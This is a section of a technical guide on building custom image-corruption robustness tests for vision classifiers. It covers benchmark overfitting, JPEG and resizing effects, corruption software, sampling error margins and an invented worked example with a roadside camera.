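### What a builder gains, and tuning to a published test

In return, the team gets a test that model developers haven't tuned for, covering the faults it cares about at strengths it controls.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers optimize for a published measure. It defines a specification as a measurable stand-in for a broad goal, as an ImageNet-C score is for robustness. Specification overfitting occurs when a method improves that measure but worsens performance on the main task or another measure.

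Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023, chosen mostly because they were highly cited. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve a measure such as robustness or fairness, and 16 of those 62 papers contained no analysis that could reveal this kind of overfitting. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the measure. Roth and colleagues include the ImageNet-C paper as a case study and say it doesn't discuss how to act on the results. That is a little harsh, since Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and provide four others for tuning.

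The review counts what researchers report, so it doesn't measure how often overfitting happens. Other experiments give more direct evidence. Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on the unfamiliar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose, but it still slightly beat ordinary training, so it doesn't meet the definition of overfitting. DeepAugment does, because its gains on ImageNet-C came with worse recognition of partly covered objects.

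*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports another example, in which training an Inception network on Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy over 11 other corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%. But accuracy fell from 51.0% to 39.6% under the strongest fog, and from 9.7% to 2.8% under the strongest loss of contrast. Someone who saw only the averages would call this network more robust and might choose it for use in fog, where it is less accurate.

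Pressure to tune could grow if a benchmark becomes part of a legal standard. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves much of the detail to standards organisations. Roth and colleagues worry that companies will then optimise for whatever the standard measures. They recommend keeping some evaluation measures out of development.

A new pipeline starts as an unseen test, but it doesn't stay one for long. If a team uses it to choose the best of 20 models, the winner's score will overstate its robustness, partly because the team picked the model that happened to do well on this particular test.

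### File formats, resizing and random seeds

Two teams can apply the same corruption at the same nominal strength and get quite different scores. The best-documented cause is file format. The released ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, whereas a team that applies the corruptions in memory skips that compression step.

The 2019 study of Gaussian noise compared the two formats. These are the accuracies of its Inception networks, in percent:

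| Corruption | Ordinary training, in memory | Noise training, in memory | Ordinary training, released files | Noise training, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all levels | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Contrast, level 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Contrast, level 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Fog, level 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog, level 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

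Noise training improves accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points when images are tested in memory, but by four points on the released compressed files. At the strongest noise level, the noise-trained network is 57% accurate in memory and 10% accurate on the files. In one example, it classifies a noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classifies the compressed copy as a submarine. For the three mildest levels of both fog and contrast, which network is better depends on the format.

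The paper attributes all of this to compression. Image size may also contribute, because the usual ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide and Inception networks normally take 299-pixel inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released an Inception-sized edition. Whatever the cause, a team shouldn't compare its own results on images corrupted in memory with published results from the files.

Taori and colleagues handled this by treating the in-memory and saved versions of 18 corruptions as separate tests. They also used copies of the ImageNetV2 photographs with JPEG settings similar to the original ImageNet's. If Zhang and colleagues applied their six custom faults in memory, the file format may explain part of any difference between the results on those faults and on their four ImageNet-C corruptions.

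The order of resizing and corruption can matter even more. Suppose a camera image is four times as wide and high as the model's input, and the program shrinks it by averaging each block of 16 pixels. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by four. At ImageNet-C's strongest setting, the standard deviation falls from 0.38 to about 0.095, which is close to the mildest setting, 0.08. A team that adds noise before shrinking could therefore report a severity 5 result for noise that is effectively severity 1. Shrinking also reduces a blur radius of ten pixels to 2.5.

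*LCMem* (2025), a study of how to detect images that a generator has memorised, shows how to describe such choices. It resizes each image to 512 × 512 pixels before corrupting it, lists every setting for six corruptions at four strengths, and gives all methods the same image pairs. The strongest blur, for example, has a standard deviation of 6 pixels, but its filter is only 9 pixels wide, which cuts off most of the blur and leaves an effective standard deviation of about 2.5. Anyone who copied the standard deviation but not the filter width would run a much harder test.

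Ordinary software choices also affect the images. *SysNoise* (2023) tests four programs for decoding image files, up to 11 resizing methods, and differences in colour conversion and numerical precision. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that changing the decoder altered accuracy by less than 0.01%, while switching between bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, and nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one of them, generally changed it by 1 to 2%.

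A difference that small can still change a close ranking, and it can come from a software default. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) resized its images with Pillow, a common Python image library, using the default method, which was nearest-neighbour at the time. Pillow has since changed its default to bicubic, a smoother method, so the same code now produces different images.

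Random seeds are easier to control, though one is easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues' program used Python's hash function to seed each image's mask of missing pixels. By default, Python changes this function's results for text every time a program starts, so they had to fix the hash seed as well as every other random generator to keep the masks the same between runs. Varying the masks probably has a tiny effect on average accuracy over 50,000 images, but it means that results can't be reproduced exactly and two models can't be compared on identical images.

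The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to generate the test images once, save them in a lossless format such as PNG, and run every model on those files. This takes more disk space, but a later change in Pillow or a forgotten seed can no longer alter the corruptions.

### Choosing the software

| Software | What it offers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-C code | The 15 corruptions and four extras at their published strengths | Settings depend on image size, and old dependencies can be hard to install |
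| imagecorruptions | Michaelis and colleagues' version of the same 19 for images of any size | A level may not match the original exactly |
| Albumentations | A large collection of image transformations for training | Usually applies changes at random, so a test needs fixed strengths |
| Kornia | Transformations that run in batches on a graphics processor | Same issue with randomness, and no standard severity scale |
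| imdeg | Becker and colleagues' collection of 59 corruptions, with tools for measuring strength | Some functions appear to do nothing or to misbehave |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Simulated optics, sensors and weather | Needs details of the camera, and has few published scores to compare with |

Downloading the original images is better than any of these alternatives for a direct comparison with published ImageNet-C results. Even the original code has been difficult to set up. The 2019 study of Gaussian noise has no in-memory results for motion blur, snow or frost because its researchers couldn't install some of the required software.

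Albumentations and Kornia are better suited to writing new corruptions than to reproducing existing ones. Both apply changes at random, which is useful in training but could leave half the images in a test unaltered unless the team sets the probability of each change to 1.

With imdeg, a team can request corruption levels on a common scale. The program first measures how much each original setting changes a sample of images (the example code uses up to 50), then picks the setting closest to the requested strength. This makes levels from different sources easier to compare, but the program can only choose from the settings in the original code. If a corruption has only five, two requested levels may get the same setting.

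Licences limit which corruption code commercial users can reuse. According to Becker and colleagues, the original ImageNet-C code has a permissive Apache licence, but the code for 3D Common Corruptions is for non-commercial use only. They found no software licence for one set of camera faults, so they wrote their own version from the published descriptions.

### What 3.75 million predictions cost

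The full ImageNet-C test requires 3.75 million predictions for each model, one for every corrupted image. A small classifier that handles 1,000 images a second finishes in just over an hour. A vision-language model that takes one second per image would need 43 days. Ten custom corruptions at five levels each would add 2.5 million predictions.

Using fewer images saves time but increases the sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

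$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The next table assumes an accuracy of 50%, where the margin is widest. "Round-robin", one of the designs that imdeg supports, cycles through all the settings and gives each image one corruption at one level.

| Design | Predictions per model | Margin for one setting | Margin for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images in all 75 settings | 3,750,000 | ±0.4 points | At most ±0.4 |
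| The same 5,000 images in all settings | 375,000 | ±1.4 points | At most ±1.4 |
| The same 1,000 images in all settings | 75,000 | ±3.1 points | At most ±3.1 |
| Round-robin, 50,000 images | 50,000 | ±3.8 points | At most ±0.4 |

Round-robin, which tests each photograph in only one of the 75 settings, gives a precise average with relatively few predictions. Reusing the same 1,000 photographs in every setting takes 75,000 predictions, and if those photographs happen to be easy, all 75 results will be too high. Round-robin makes 50,000 predictions on 50,000 different photographs, so easy and hard ones mostly balance out. But each setting gets only about 667 images, which makes round-robin a poor way to find out which fault breaks a model.

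Whatever the design, every model should be tested on the same images with the same random noise. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of 5,000 images, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points. The margin would be about ±2.0 points if each model were tested on its own random sample.

A small sample should also keep the classes in proportion. A random thousand images from ImageNet would miss roughly a third of its 1,000 classes. Taori and colleagues ran their compute-intensive adversarial attacks on a class-balanced tenth of the images for most models, and drew larger error bars for those results.

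Computing often costs less than the rest of the work on a custom pipeline. The builder also has to write and check the code, collect real images with the faults the pipeline simulates, and pay people to label them.

### A roadside camera, from fault list to report

Suppose a road authority wants to choose between two classifiers that sort passing vehicles into eight types. The camera is fixed to a pole, and the system cuts each vehicle out of the frame before classifying it. (All the details and results here are invented.)

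**The fault list.** The team reads the maintenance logs and looks through a random sample of stored frames from a whole year. It finds eight common faults, then checks which of them existing code already covers:

| Fault | Test corruption | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at night | ImageNet-C Gaussian noise | Reference |
| Fast traffic in poor light | ImageNet-C motion blur | Reference |
| Lens out of focus | ImageNet-C defocus blur | Reference |
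| Slow data connection | ImageNet-C JPEG compression | Reference |
| Fog | Fog that thickens with distance | Added |
| Rain and dirt on the housing | Blurred, partly transparent patches | Added |
| Headlight glare | Bright streaks and halos | Held back |
| Damaged video data | Shifted or miscoloured blocks | Held back |

The four reference corruptions keep their original code and all five severity levels. Their scores won't be comparable with published ImageNet-C scores, because the photographs and classes are different. But other teams can apply the same corruptions to their own images, and readers will know what the corruptions are.

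The distance-based fog is easier than usual here because the camera never moves. The team can measure the distance to each part of the road once and reuse the measurements.

To check its set-up, the team runs an ordinary ResNet-50 on the released ImageNet-C files before testing its own models. It should use the version with a clean error of about 24%, since newer versions with the same name are more accurate. Combining Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores with the AlexNet errors in *VITA* gives the expected error rates: about 71% for Gaussian noise, 61% for motion blur and 47% for JPEG compression. If the team gets 60% for Gaussian noise, something is wrong with its resizing, its files or its copy of the model.

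For each of the other four faults, the team collects 200 real examples and sets three strength levels to match mild, typical and severe cases. It plots the image-similarity scores to catch coding errors and asks a few people to label the severe images. It then records the corruptions, strengths, scoring and main comparison in a dated file before running the two models. If it later finds a bug and has to change a setting, it reports the results from before and after the change.

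The developers may see six of the faults and train on them if they disclose it. A colleague withholds glare and damaged video until the final test. These two are different kinds of fault from the six, so they give some idea of how the models will handle a fault that isn't on the list. Because both occur on this road, they join the visible list after the test, and the next round needs new held-back faults.

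The team tests each model on the clean images, 20 settings of the reference corruptions and 12 settings of the other faults, which makes 33 versions of each image. With 4,000 vehicles, each model makes 132,000 predictions, which take about 22 minutes at 100 a second. The team uses only one picture of each vehicle and spreads the sample over many days to keep the images independent.

**Checking against real images.** The team also labels 600 vehicles from frames with real fog, rain, dirt and other faults. None of these frames helped to set the strengths. The summary looks like this:

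| Test | Model A, % correct | Model B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94 | 93 |
| Four reference corruptions | 78 | 83 |
| Two added faults | 81 | 76 |
| Two held-back faults | 79 | 75 |
| 600 real degraded images | 74 | 69 |

Model B scores higher on the reference corruptions alone, but model A scores higher on both the added faults and the real images. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the real images, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about ±3 points, so A's five-point lead probably isn't luck.

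Both models do worse on the real images than on any synthetic group, so the synthetic scores overestimate real performance. If B had scored higher than A on the real images, the team should have trusted that result over the simulations and reported the disagreement. Adjusting the simulations until they matched the real results would have defeated the purpose of the check.

Becker and colleagues recommend that a report name the corruption software, its severity settings, the category of each corruption, the method for selecting images and the metrics for measuring strength. The team also reports the file format, the resizing method, software versions and random seeds. It publishes the accuracy for all 33 settings because readers who work with foggier roads will want to weight them differently.

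The road authority probably can't release photographs of people's number plates. It can still publish its code, apply the four new corruptions to public ImageNet photographs, and report how ResNet-50 and AlexNet score on them. Other teams could then check that their copy of the code gives the same results and use these scores as a first comparison.

### When an existing benchmark is enough

A researcher who wants to show that a new training method improves general robustness should normally use an existing benchmark, because a private test would remove the comparison with earlier methods. Adding a second public set, such as ImageNet-C-bar, takes less work than writing a new one and can check whether the method was tuned to the first benchmark. An existing benchmark is also enough for a first selection from a long list of models.

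A new pipeline makes sense when a team knows of a fault that existing tests don't cover, the fault is common or dangerous, and the result could change what the team buys or builds. The team also needs some real images of the fault, or a plan to get them. Without those, it can still use the pipeline to look for weaknesses, but it shouldn't use the scores to approve a system.

Adding one corruption to the standard set is often enough. The team can first check how much it overlaps with the most similar existing corruption, using a thousand images and several dissimilar models. In the roadside example, testing the dirt patches would have taken an afternoon and might have shown that the standard set needed nothing else.
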